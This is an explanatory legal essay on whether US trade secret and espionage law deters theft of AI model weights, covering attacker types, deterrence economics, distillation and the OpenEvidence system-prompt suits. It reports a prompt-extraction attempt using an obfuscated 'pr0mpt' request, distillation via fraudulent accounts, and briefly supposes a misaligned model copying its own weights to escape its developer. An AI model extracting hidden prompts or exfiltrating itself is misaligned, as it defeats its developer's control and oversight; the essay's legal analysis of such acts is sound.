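# Trade secret and computer crime law as a deterrent to the theft of AI model weights

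## What is stolen when model weights are stolen, and how could law prevent it?

Trade secret law and computer crime law are the main tools that prosecutors and companies in the United States have against someone who copies an AI model's weights without permission. A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs become useful. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, can take up terabytes. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

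Model weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to produce than to use. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against a running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the network's parts fit together, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

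RAND's July 2026 follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), compares weights with the know-how behind them, such as training recipes and network designs. Know-how is in some respects more valuable to steal, since it helps with every later model, but only for an organization with the chips, data and engineers to use it. A weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research. Weights are also easier to guard than know-how, because a developer can keep the file on a few secured servers, while an engineer can memorize a training technique and leave with it.

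The value of stolen weights can be overestimated. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post, Banerjee argues that a thief who sold public access to a stolen model would probably be undercut by the developer, which has more chips. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained them. And if freely downloadable models trail the frontier by only a few months, a stolen model gives the thief only a few months' lead over what anyone can download. This last objection is a good one for a model already on sale, but it is much weaker for an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research, and Banerjee sees decent value in stealing such a model.

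The theft of model weights can harm people other than the developer. A company that serves its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy. Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals and then use it for, say, weapons development or mass surveillance.

No one can take back copied weights. The owner still has them and has lost only sole possession. Every copy is as good as the original and can produce more copies, and a court can order a defendant to delete the file but cannot reach recipients it cannot identify. In early 2023, Meta was sharing its language model LLaMA with researchers under strict access controls when someone with authorized access posted the weights on a public forum, according to training material from the security company Snyk. By 2024, RAND counted at least one leading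 model, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked", citing press coverage of LLaMA and of a model from the French company Mistral. Legal action after the copying can therefore help only for a short time, before the weights become public, so most of the law's value has to come from deterring the theft.

Unlike weight theft, distillation copies abilities from a model without copying its weights, by training another model on its outputs. In September 2026, US security agencies warned that six China-based firms were distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

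### Who would steal them

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and the 2026 follow-up reprints those classes unchanged.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
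|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
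| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

This scale measures how hard an attacker is to keep out, but it is a poor guide to who would fear prosecution. RAND put disgruntled employees and crime syndicates in one class because a robust defense against either takes a similar investment. But the employee has a home, a salary and a career within reach of a US court, while the syndicate may have nothing there. For a question about law, it is more useful to ask what each thief wants and could lose.

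An employee leaving for a rival usually wants a better job, or a head start in it. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that a former employee sent more than 100 files on an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple. The files concerned hardware rather than model weights, and the claim is so far only OpenAI's. But an employee moving to a rival has a lot to lose from a conviction, so the threat of punishment should deter such people if it deters anyone.

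Other insiders' motives are less clear. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about September 30, 2026, and determined that someone had installed it only two days earlier. Camera footage had shown an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several dates, and he was arrested on October 9. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and goes to trial on January 20, 2027. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. He faces a single count of secretly recording conversations, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. OpenAI says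 it found no proof that he took source code.

Contractors and outside evaluators have access granted by the developer but work for someone else. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies, on the day it was announced. They succeeded partly because one of them was, or worked for, an Anthropic contractor, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*. The group reportedly used the model, which is much less serious than copying its weights. A security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed thought that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. An individual contractor who leaks a model risks losing the contract, but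 an evaluation firm risks more because other developers are then unlikely to give it access to their models.

Criminal groups want money, but it is unclear who would pay them. Banerjee guesses that a government might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, then doubts it for the reasons already mentioned. For a group working from a country that does not extradite to the United States, an American indictment may be little more than a travel restriction. Some break-ins by outsiders also stay secret for a long time. Early in 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work and took details of the company's technology, and OpenAI did not disclose it publicly, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

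Foreign states are the strongest attackers and the least afraid of prosecution, since their officers work under orders from inside their own country. They may worry more about exposure. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a secret trigger phrase into its model and later test a suspicious rival product with it, so a state that stole weights would have reason to keep its copy private. The threat of prison may still deter the insiders a state relies on, since RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company.

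That leaves the person who leaks on principle, because they believe the model should belong to everyone. Such a leaker earns nothing and may have accepted the punishment in advance. The main criminal provision on trade secret theft is also an awkward fit, since it requires an intent to benefit someone economically. Yet a leaker of this kind does the most lasting damage, because publication is the whole aim. (Banerjee adds one more candidate, a misaligned model that copies its own weights to escape its developer. No criminal penalty bears on that.)

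### What a penalty can do

Deterrence is the prevention of crime by the threat of punishment. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, describes it in NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) as a theory of choice, in which people balance the benefits of a crime against its costs. The economic version comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, who assumed that a person offends when the expected gain beats what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, put the cost side in one line: as a first approximation, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain loss of $100. Splitting the chance of punishment into two steps gives

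expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of conviction once detected × size of the penalty

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that an employer notices a theft, prosecutors win a conviction in 40% of the thefts that employers notice, and the sentence is five years. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5, or one year in prison. Doubling the sentence would raise it to two years, as would raising the chance of detection to 100%. These two changes have the same effect in the formula, but people may not respond to them equally. Becker reported a common view among those with judicial experience that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, and NIJ reads the later research the same way.

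Because the terms multiply, the product is zero if any one of them is zero. A life sentence therefore does not deter an intelligence officer who will never be tried in an American court.

The more a thief stands to gain, the harsher the penalty needed to deter the theft. For a thief who is indifferent to risk, stealing is worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. With Banerjee's hypothetical $100 million buyer and the 20% overall chance of conviction from the example above, the penalty would have to feel like a $500 million loss to cancel the gain. Hardly any individual could pay such a fine, so deterrence has to come from prison. But few employees will ever meet such a buyer, and a 20% chance of prison is a substantial deterrent for someone whose gain is a raise and a signing bonus.

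Stigler made two further points that fit weights rather well. First, repeated theft raises the risk of getting caught. If each theft carries a 10% chance of detection, a person who steals ten times has about a 65% chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.9^10), so a calculating offender prefers a few very large thefts to many small ones. Copying a weight file is a very large theft that only has to happen once. Second, the penalty should increase with the harm, which he called marginal deterrence. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if leaking a confidential test report and copying the weights drew the same sentence, someone already set on leaking the report would have no legal reason not to copy the weights too.

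Punishment serves purposes besides deterrence, but it is less useful for them than usual when model weights are stolen. Prison stops a burglar from breaking into more houses, but jailing an engineer who has already passed on the weights does not stop others from using the copies. Compensation may cover the developer's lost sales, if the defendant can pay, but it does nothing for strangers harmed by misuse of the model.

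Physical and technical security, unlike legal deterrence, works whether or not the thief is afraid. Stigler observed that Fort Knox is harder to enter than a liquor store, and that owners of large properties have to do much of their own guarding. RAND matched its five attacker classes with five security levels. A developer at level 3 (SL3) can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun turning the highest level into a detailed standard. Practice seems to lag well behind. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. If that is still roughly right, many developers cannot yet count on stopping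 their own insiders. The best reason to take the law seriously here is that insiders are also the people with the most to fear from a US court.

Security and deterrence also reinforce each other. Access logs and limits on copying block some thefts and make others more likely to be detected. RAND expected the large size of the weights file to make unauthorized copying easier to notice.

### The statutes and the evaluator question

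Three federal statutes supply most of the legal threat. The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets a crime, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner sue, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who get into computers, or parts of them, without permission. In a criminal case, the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and can win a prison sentence. In a civil case, the owner must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can win money and court orders.

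These laws already apply to outside evaluators. It is unclear whether they are enough for a new kind of evaluator, one accredited by statute to test AI models or audit their developers. Serious testing can require deep access, in some cases perhaps to the weights themselves, and each organization with that access is one more place from which the weights could leak. The accrediting statute could include special criminal penalties for these evaluators. But an evaluator who copied weights today would already risk prosecution, so the case for a new penalty depends on whether it would make detection or conviction more likely, or would only lengthen a sentence that evaluators already have reason to fear.

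## Are model weights a trade secret?

Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers almost certainly qualify as a trade secret under US law, although no court appears to have ruled on the question. The Economic Espionage Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) both use the definition in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3). It covers information that has economic value because it is secret, that rivals cannot readily work out by proper means, and that the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. If weights fail any part of this test, a prosecutor would have to rely on other laws.

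### The definition, part by part

Weights are plainly information, and a file of numbers easily fits the types of information that can be a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for criminal trials in California and other western states, covers "all forms and types" of scientific, technical and engineering information, including formulas, compilations and codes, however it is stored.

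Economic value takes more thought because it has to come from the secrecy. A large training bill does not prove that it does. A more useful test is what the developer would lose if every rival received the weights tomorrow. The developer of a frontier model sold by the token would lose most of its power to set prices, since anyone with enough chips could sell the identical model. It might lose very little from the release of an old model that free downloads already match.

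To be a trade secret, information must also be something rivals cannot readily work out by proper means. Training starts from random numbers, so even a competitor with the same data and training method would normally end up with different weights. The competitor's model might be just as good, but building it is legal and leaves the original weights secret. Customers also cannot simply work out the weights from the model's answers.

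The requirement to take reasonable measures is the one that depends on the developer's own conduct. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a case in which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a claim over software code proceed because the owner said it had made employees sign confidentiality agreements. The defendants had argued that such agreements alone were not enough. The court replied that reasonableness depends on "the nature of the trade secret and the context in which it exists". This is a low bar, but the case was at an early stage, when a court takes the owner's account as true. At trial, a defendant could argue that a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars requires much more protection than confidentiality agreements.

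Most frontier developers should still meet the requirement to take reasonable precautions. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), the Rutgers law professor Camilla Hrdy observes that courts give great deference to technical precautions, such as passwords, and to terms of use that restrict what customers may do. The precautions need not succeed, since otherwise no stolen secret would qualify. A developer's weights can therefore be a trade secret even if its security would stop a careless employee but not a foreign intelligence service.

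Commentators differ slightly in how confident they are that weights qualify as trade secrets. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the litigator Sarah Tishler writes that frontier weights "comfortably" meet the definition, as compiled software has for years. Hrdy writes that they "potentially" do. She points out that AI companies evidently regard weights as secrets, since weights are a big part of what they release when they call a model open source. A judge might see them differently, but for a closed model it is hard to see which part of the definition a defendant could successfully challenge.

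Rulings are lacking partly because cases can fail on other grounds first. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time in June 2026, without leave to amend it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In her view, asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Because the suit failed for lack of adequate allegations of wrongdoing by OpenAI, its dismissal does little to clarify which parts of an AI system can be secrets.

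### Why patents and copyright fit weights poorly

A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention, and Hrdy notes that publication can happen in as little as 18 months. A developer that wanted to patent the weights themselves would have to disclose what it is trying to keep from rivals.

Patenting the methods behind the weights is more realistic, but it also has problems. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, a law firm's guide, discusses *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), in which the appeals court for patent cases held that generic machine learning steps are an abstract idea, and so unpatentable, even when applied in a new field. An applicant can get around this by describing the technique in more detail, but that may reveal what the company hoped to keep secret. Hrdy adds that infringement would be hard to detect, since a rival's training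 runs are also secret. Patent law also requires a human inventor, as the same court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), while trade secret law does not.

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. It can protect the training code, which engineers write, but an algorithm rather than a person sets the value of each weight. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* notes that decisions by the Copyright Office and the Patent Office have limited protection for what AI generates. Weights differ slightly from other AI output because people design the process that produces them, and a court might find enough authorship in those design choices. If it did, developers would still have copyright protection after a leak, when trade secret protection is failing, because copyright survives publication.

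### How a developer can lose the secret

The simplest way to lose trade secret protection for model weights is to publish them. Meta has published the weights of some of its Llama models, and OpenAI has published those of one model, so neither company can now call those weights secret. Each can still enforce its license terms, and each keeps its rights in anything it held back, such as the training data or a stronger model.

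When weights leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did in 2023, the owner has not chosen to give up secrecy, and the legal effect is less clear. A person who posts weights in breach of a duty of secrecy misappropriates them, as does a company that downloads them knowing, or having reason to know, how they got out. The definition of misappropriation in the U.S. Code (2021) also covers some people who acquire a secret by accident or mistake, if they use it and had reason to know that it was a trade secret before they materially changed their position, for instance by building a business on it. But as copies spread, the weights become generally known among the companies that could profit from them, and at some point they are no longer secret, though the statute doesn't specify how many downloads that takes.

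Trade secret law is weakest against public leaks, which are the hardest kind of theft to undo. If a rival steals weights and hides them, they remain secret and the developer keeps its claim against the rival. A leaker who publishes the weights is just as liable, but the later others obtain them, the less they have to fear from the law.

A developer with careless security can lose its trade secret claim before any theft occurs. If it left its weights on an open server, even a deliberate thief could argue that there was no trade secret to take. Hrdy argues in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that chatbots slightly raise the standard of security required, because employees may paste confidential material into them. This matters more for know-how than for weights, because terabytes of weights are too large to paste into a chatbot.

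Finally, an owner can lose a trade secret by disclosing it to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) reports on *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, in which a woman claimed trade secrets in frameworks she had created with ChatGPT. The court dismissed her DTSA claims because she had voluntarily disclosed the frameworks to OpenAI while creating them. It relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which such a disclosure extinguishes the owner's right.

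### What happens when an evaluator gets the weights

A developer that gives its weights to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement does not lose trade secret protection. The agreement counts as one of the developer's reasonable measures and creates the duty that was missing in *Trinidad*.

Breaching that duty can be misappropriation even if the person obtained the weights lawfully. Under § 1839(5), it is enough to disclose or use a secret without consent after acquiring it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. If a developer lets an evaluation firm run safety tests on the weights, and the firm uses them to improve its own product, that use is unlawful even though the firm's access was lawful. If a competitor pays one of the firm's employees for a copy, the competitor is liable too, because inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy is an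 improper means of acquiring a secret.

The law already covers evaluators fairly well, as long as an agreement binds them to secrecy. That agreement has to cover everyone who handles the weights, including subcontractors and cloud providers. A statute obliging developers to give accredited evaluators access to weights would need to impose a duty of secrecy or require a contract that does. Otherwise the developer could face the *Monsanto* problem through no choice of its own. An evaluator that tests the model only through an interface, and never holds the weights, poses much less risk.

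### Improper means and reverse engineering

Whether someone has wrongly acquired a trade secret usually depends on how they got it. Section 1839(6) defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy (or inducing one), and espionage "through electronic or other means". It excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition. Trade secret law therefore does not stop a company from buying a rival's machine, taking it apart and building its own version.

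Copying a weight file without permission is easy to classify as misappropriation. An employee who takes the file breaches a duty, a hacker commits electronic espionage, and a buyer who pays an insider commits bribery or induces a breach of duty. Distillation is harder to classify because the distiller only queries the model.

The best-documented examples come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so they went through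 resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, based on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. It said the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, but did not call them theft of trade secrets. Whether they were is an open legal question.

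The case for misappropriation relies on *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which Beck Reed Riden discusses at length. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million price quotes from a public insurance website in four days. No single quote was secret, since anyone could look one up. But the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could", and said that taking an otherwise infeasible amount of data this way might well be improper. Distillers also send automated queries on a scale that no person could match, and Tishler can easily imagine a court applying the same reasoning to them.

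The fake accounts also help the developer's case, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. Jurors may also be unsympathetic to the distiller. Hrdy and two co-authors found evidence of an "anti-AI bias", in which judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI to get the secret.

However, the DTSA excludes reverse engineering from improper means. That exclusion arguably covers distillation, in which a distiller pays for access to a product, studies how it behaves and builds a competing one. Developers reply that their terms of use forbid this, but courts disagree on how much that matters. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, cites decisions holding that a breach of terms of service does not make reverse engineering improper, while Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, notes that some courts have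 gone the other way. Hrdy has argued that distillation may be improper means as well as a breach of contract. But she has also made a strong argument against letting contracts decide the matter, in an article described by the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law. She reasons that because Congress made reverse engineering lawful in the DTSA, federal law should override any state law that would turn it back into misappropriation.

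A more basic difficulty is identifying what secret the distiller has acquired. The distiller has not acquired the weights, since its own model has different weights and may differ in size and design. In *Compulife*, each quote was a piece of the collection that the owner wanted to protect, so enough quotes added up to a copy of a large part of it. Sixteen million answers from Claude do not add up to any part of Claude's weights. Tishler quotes one reply, that the real secret is "the aggregate of learned representations", which the developer has chosen to offer only through controlled access. This seems strained for ordinary answers, because the developer sells the ability to produce them. Using fake accounts makes the means improper, but the developer still has to show that the distiller acquired something secret.

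The argument is stronger when distillers seek something the developer withholds. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the internal reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. If a developer hides its model's full reasoning from customers, that reasoning has a much stronger claim to be a secret than the answers do.

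Proof would be difficult even if a court accepted the theory. At trial in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026, Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Validation is a legitimate use, but from outside it looks much like distillation because both involve large batches of structured questions. A developer would have to show that its rival used the answers for training. Liability is also unclear for those who later build on a distilled model. Tishler gives the example of a startup that builds on a free model and only later learns that the model's makers had distilled it from someone else's.

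### The OpenEvidence cases

US courts have come closest to these questions in a set of lawsuits by OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose AI model answers doctors' medical questions. Two of the lawsuits concerned the company's system prompt, a set of instructions, normally hidden from users, for how a model should behave.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, and its chief medical officer, Louis Mullie. The complaint accused Mullie of trying to trick OpenEvidence's model into revealing its instructions, a technique lawyers call prompt injection. One of his messages asked whether the antibiotic bacitracin belongs to a certain class of drugs and then told the model to give its "pr0mpt", with a zero for the letter o.

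Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) answered that OpenEvidence had never identified its secret. OpenEvidence had called the prompt a "blueprint", a "brain" and a "crown jewel", but had not shown the text to the court, even under seal. Pathway also said it had acquired nothing. The complaint described one 15-minute chat, and by Pathway's account the model kept replying that the question was outside its scope. The civil definition of misappropriation covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, so Pathway argued that a failed attempt does not count. Pathway also noted that Anthropic publishes its own system prompts, and that an OpenEvidence engineer had opened a Pathway account while posing as a physician.

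These are good arguments, and the point about attempts looks right on the wording of the civil statute. But the court never ruled on them. Another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 while reserving the right to bring the claims again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue them in a similar suit it had filed against Doximity in June.

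That suit did not resolve the question either. Doximity argued that a system prompt cannot be secret if anyone can get it by asking. According to Steptoe, OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade secret claims, so the court did not decide whether prompt injection is an improper means. Doximity and its co-defendants later admitted that they had "caused queries regarding a 'system prompt'" to go to OpenEvidence's platform. The contract claims survived a motion to dismiss, and the two companies then settled, as Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, on October 20, 2026.

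A third suit involved conduct closer to distillation. OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of trying to build an imitation of its model by asking it more than 600 tailored questions. OpenEvidence sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but made no trade secret claim. Steptoe suggests that this may be because anyone who questions a model can see its answers. In a letter filed on October 31, 2025, the companies told the court that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

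Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains why a future court could rule either way on whether a system prompt is a trade secret. If simple prompts can extract the system prompt, it looks readily ascertainable, which would end its protection. But the definition of a trade secret excludes only information that rivals can readily ascertain by proper means, so a court that found prompt injection improper could still protect the system prompt. Another court might see prompt injection as ordinary reverse engineering.

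Weights are safer than system prompts on this point because a model can output its system prompt but not its weights. Breach of contract has the best record so far as a claim against distillation and prompt injection, but a contract binds only people who accepted its terms, and breaching it does not carry a prison sentence.

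## What does the Economic Espionage Act punish?

People who take trade secrets face prison mainly under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, covers an engineer who takes model weights to a rival company. Section 1831, economic espionage, covers someone who takes them for a foreign government. The table compares the two crimes using the text of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions. The $250,000 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service (2014).

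| | § 1831, economic espionage | § 1832, theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying or sending a trade secret without authorization, or receiving one known to be stolen | The same |
| State of mind | Intending or knowing that the offense will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Intending an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and intending or knowing that the owner will suffer injury |
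| Link to commerce | None | The secret relates to a product or service that someone uses, or means to use, in trade across state or national borders |
| Longest prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Largest fine for a person | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Largest fine for an organization | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

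These limits apply to each count, and a defendant who took several secrets can face several counts. Fines can also exceed these limits when the gain or loss is substantial.

### The act and the state of mind

The statute lists copying, downloading, uploading and sending alongside stealing, so it covers taking a copy of the weights even if the developer still has its own. Permission to handle the file is no defense if it did not include permission to copy it. An evaluator who may test the weights but not take them away commits the prohibited act by copying them to a private drive. The statute also covers anyone who buys or possesses a secret knowing that it was stolen, such as a rival that knowingly pays for a stolen file.

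The state of mind is usually harder to prove than the copying, which may show up in server logs. But § 1832's state-of-mind requirement should not be much of an obstacle to prosecuting an engineer who takes weights to a new employer, because the engineer intends the new employer to benefit and can hardly claim not to know that the old one would be harmed.

A person who leaks weights on principle is a harder case. Section 1832 requires intent to benefit "anyone" other than the owner economically. Free weights save many companies money, but the leaker has to intend that benefit, and foreseeing it may not be enough. Section 1831 is a closer fit because the benefit to a foreign government need not be economic, and knowing about it is sufficient. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who publishes a frontier model knows that foreign intelligence services will download it. That would be an aggressive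 use of an espionage law, and the prosecutor would have to prove what this leaker actually knew.

Section 1831 can apply even when the foreign customer for a theft is not a government ministry, because it also covers thefts that benefit a foreign instrumentality. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a law firm's commentary, notes that this term means any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A state-backed AI company could qualify even if private investors held most of its shares. The prosecutor would still have to show that the thief intended the theft to benefit the state or knew that it would.

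The Act also protects some whistleblowers. Under § 1833, a person is immune from liability under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who found signs of a crime in a developer's confidential test results could give the results to a regulator in confidence, but this immunity would not cover posting them online.

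### Attempt, conspiracy and forfeiture

Neither crime requires a successful theft. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalty as the completed crime, and a conspiracy requires only an agreement and one act by any member toward carrying it out. In the civil suit over OpenEvidence's system prompt, Pathway could argue that a failed attempt to get a secret is not misappropriation, but that argument would not work in a criminal case.

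Early prosecution matters a lot for weights because nobody can take back the copies. If a developer's monitoring stops an engineer's transfer after a tenth of the file has gone, the fragment is useless, but the engineer may already have committed a crime with a ten-year maximum sentence. Two employees who agree to sell the weights may also have committed such a crime once one of them has copied a password for the purpose. Prosecutors must still prove intent, which gets harder the earlier they step in.

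A convicted thief must also pay restitution to the victim. The Congressional Research Service adds that the government can confiscate property that the thief gained from the offense or used to commit it. For stolen weights, that could include the money from selling them and the servers that store and run the model.

### The Goldman Sachs code

Congress has changed the wording of § 1832 since 1996 because of a case about trading software. Before the Economic Espionage Act, federal prosecutors often had to rely on the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move stolen "goods, wares, merchandise" worth $5,000 or more across state lines. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that this law did not cover bootleg recordings, since the bootleggers had infringed a copyright without taking anything physical from its owner. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that it did not cover source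 code taken from an employer.

The 1996 Act dealt with that problem but introduced another by requiring that the secret relate to or be included in a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. The House added this condition. The original Senate bill would have covered any "proprietary economic information" worth at least $100,000.

Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer on Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system, which makes large numbers of trades within fractions of a second. *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, describes how he took its code. He was earning $400,000 when Teza, a Chicago startup, offered him over $1 million to help build its own trading system. Such systems usually take a team years to build, but Teza's founder expected one in six months. On his last day at Goldman,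 in June 2009, Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of the firm's code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He then deleted the encryption program and the history of his commands. Four weeks later, he took some of the code to meetings at Teza on a laptop and a flash drive, and the FBI arrested him at Newark airport on his way back.

Aleynikov took his employer's secrets to a competitor. A jury convicted him under both § 1832 and the stolen property law, and the trial judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In February 2012, the day after hearing his appeal, the Second Circuit reversed both convictions.

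Its opinion, published that April, held that uploaded code is not a stolen "good", because Aleynikov had taken nothing physical. The question under § 1832 was whether Goldman had produced its trading system for commerce. The trial judge thought so, because the system's whole purpose was to trade on national markets. The appeals court answered that, read this broadly, "produced for" would cover every product placed in commerce and make the words "placed in" redundant. It took "produced for" to mean products on their way to market, such as prototypes. Goldman did not intend to sell or license its system, so the statute did not cover it.

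The court had some good support for this reading. Section 1831 contains no such condition, which suggests that Congress put it in § 1832 on purpose. At oral argument, the government could not name a single product that affected interstate commerce but fell outside its own reading. Courts also resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. But the result was perverse, because Goldman's profits from the system depended on nobody else having it. Under the court's reading, § 1832 gave a product less protection the more valuable it was to keep off the market. Judge Guido Calabresi joined the decision but doubted that Congress had meant to exempt such behavior, and he urged Congress to return to the issue.

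### What the gap would have meant for weights

The old wording of § 1832 would have protected only some weights. A model that a developer was preparing to sell would have qualified, as a prototype does. A model that customers use only over the internet might not have qualified, because the developer sells a service and the old text mentioned only products. A model that the developer kept for its own use, for instance to speed up its research, would have resembled Goldman's trading system, so an engineer who copied it for an American rival would probably have committed no crime under § 1832.

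That would have been a serious gap, since such models may be the ones most worth stealing. Section 1831 would have covered these models all along, but only if the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would.

Jurrens (2013) writes in a law review note that the decision "shocked Congress into action". Congress quickly amended the Act, replacing the old condition on December 28, 2012 with "a product or service used in or intended for use in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman's system would easily meet the new condition because Goldman used it to trade on national exchanges.

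A model used only inside an AI company should normally meet the commerce requirement too. The secret only has to relate to a product or service intended for use in commerce, as a research model does when it helps to build the next commercial model. A defendant might still have an argument that a purely experimental model, unconnected to anything the developer sells, does not meet the requirement. Before the 2012 amendment, the Second Circuit had pointed out that Congress usually writes "affecting" commerce when it wants to use its full power over commerce, and Congress did not adopt that word in the amendment. But this defense looks weak if the model was stolen from a company whose business is selling AI.

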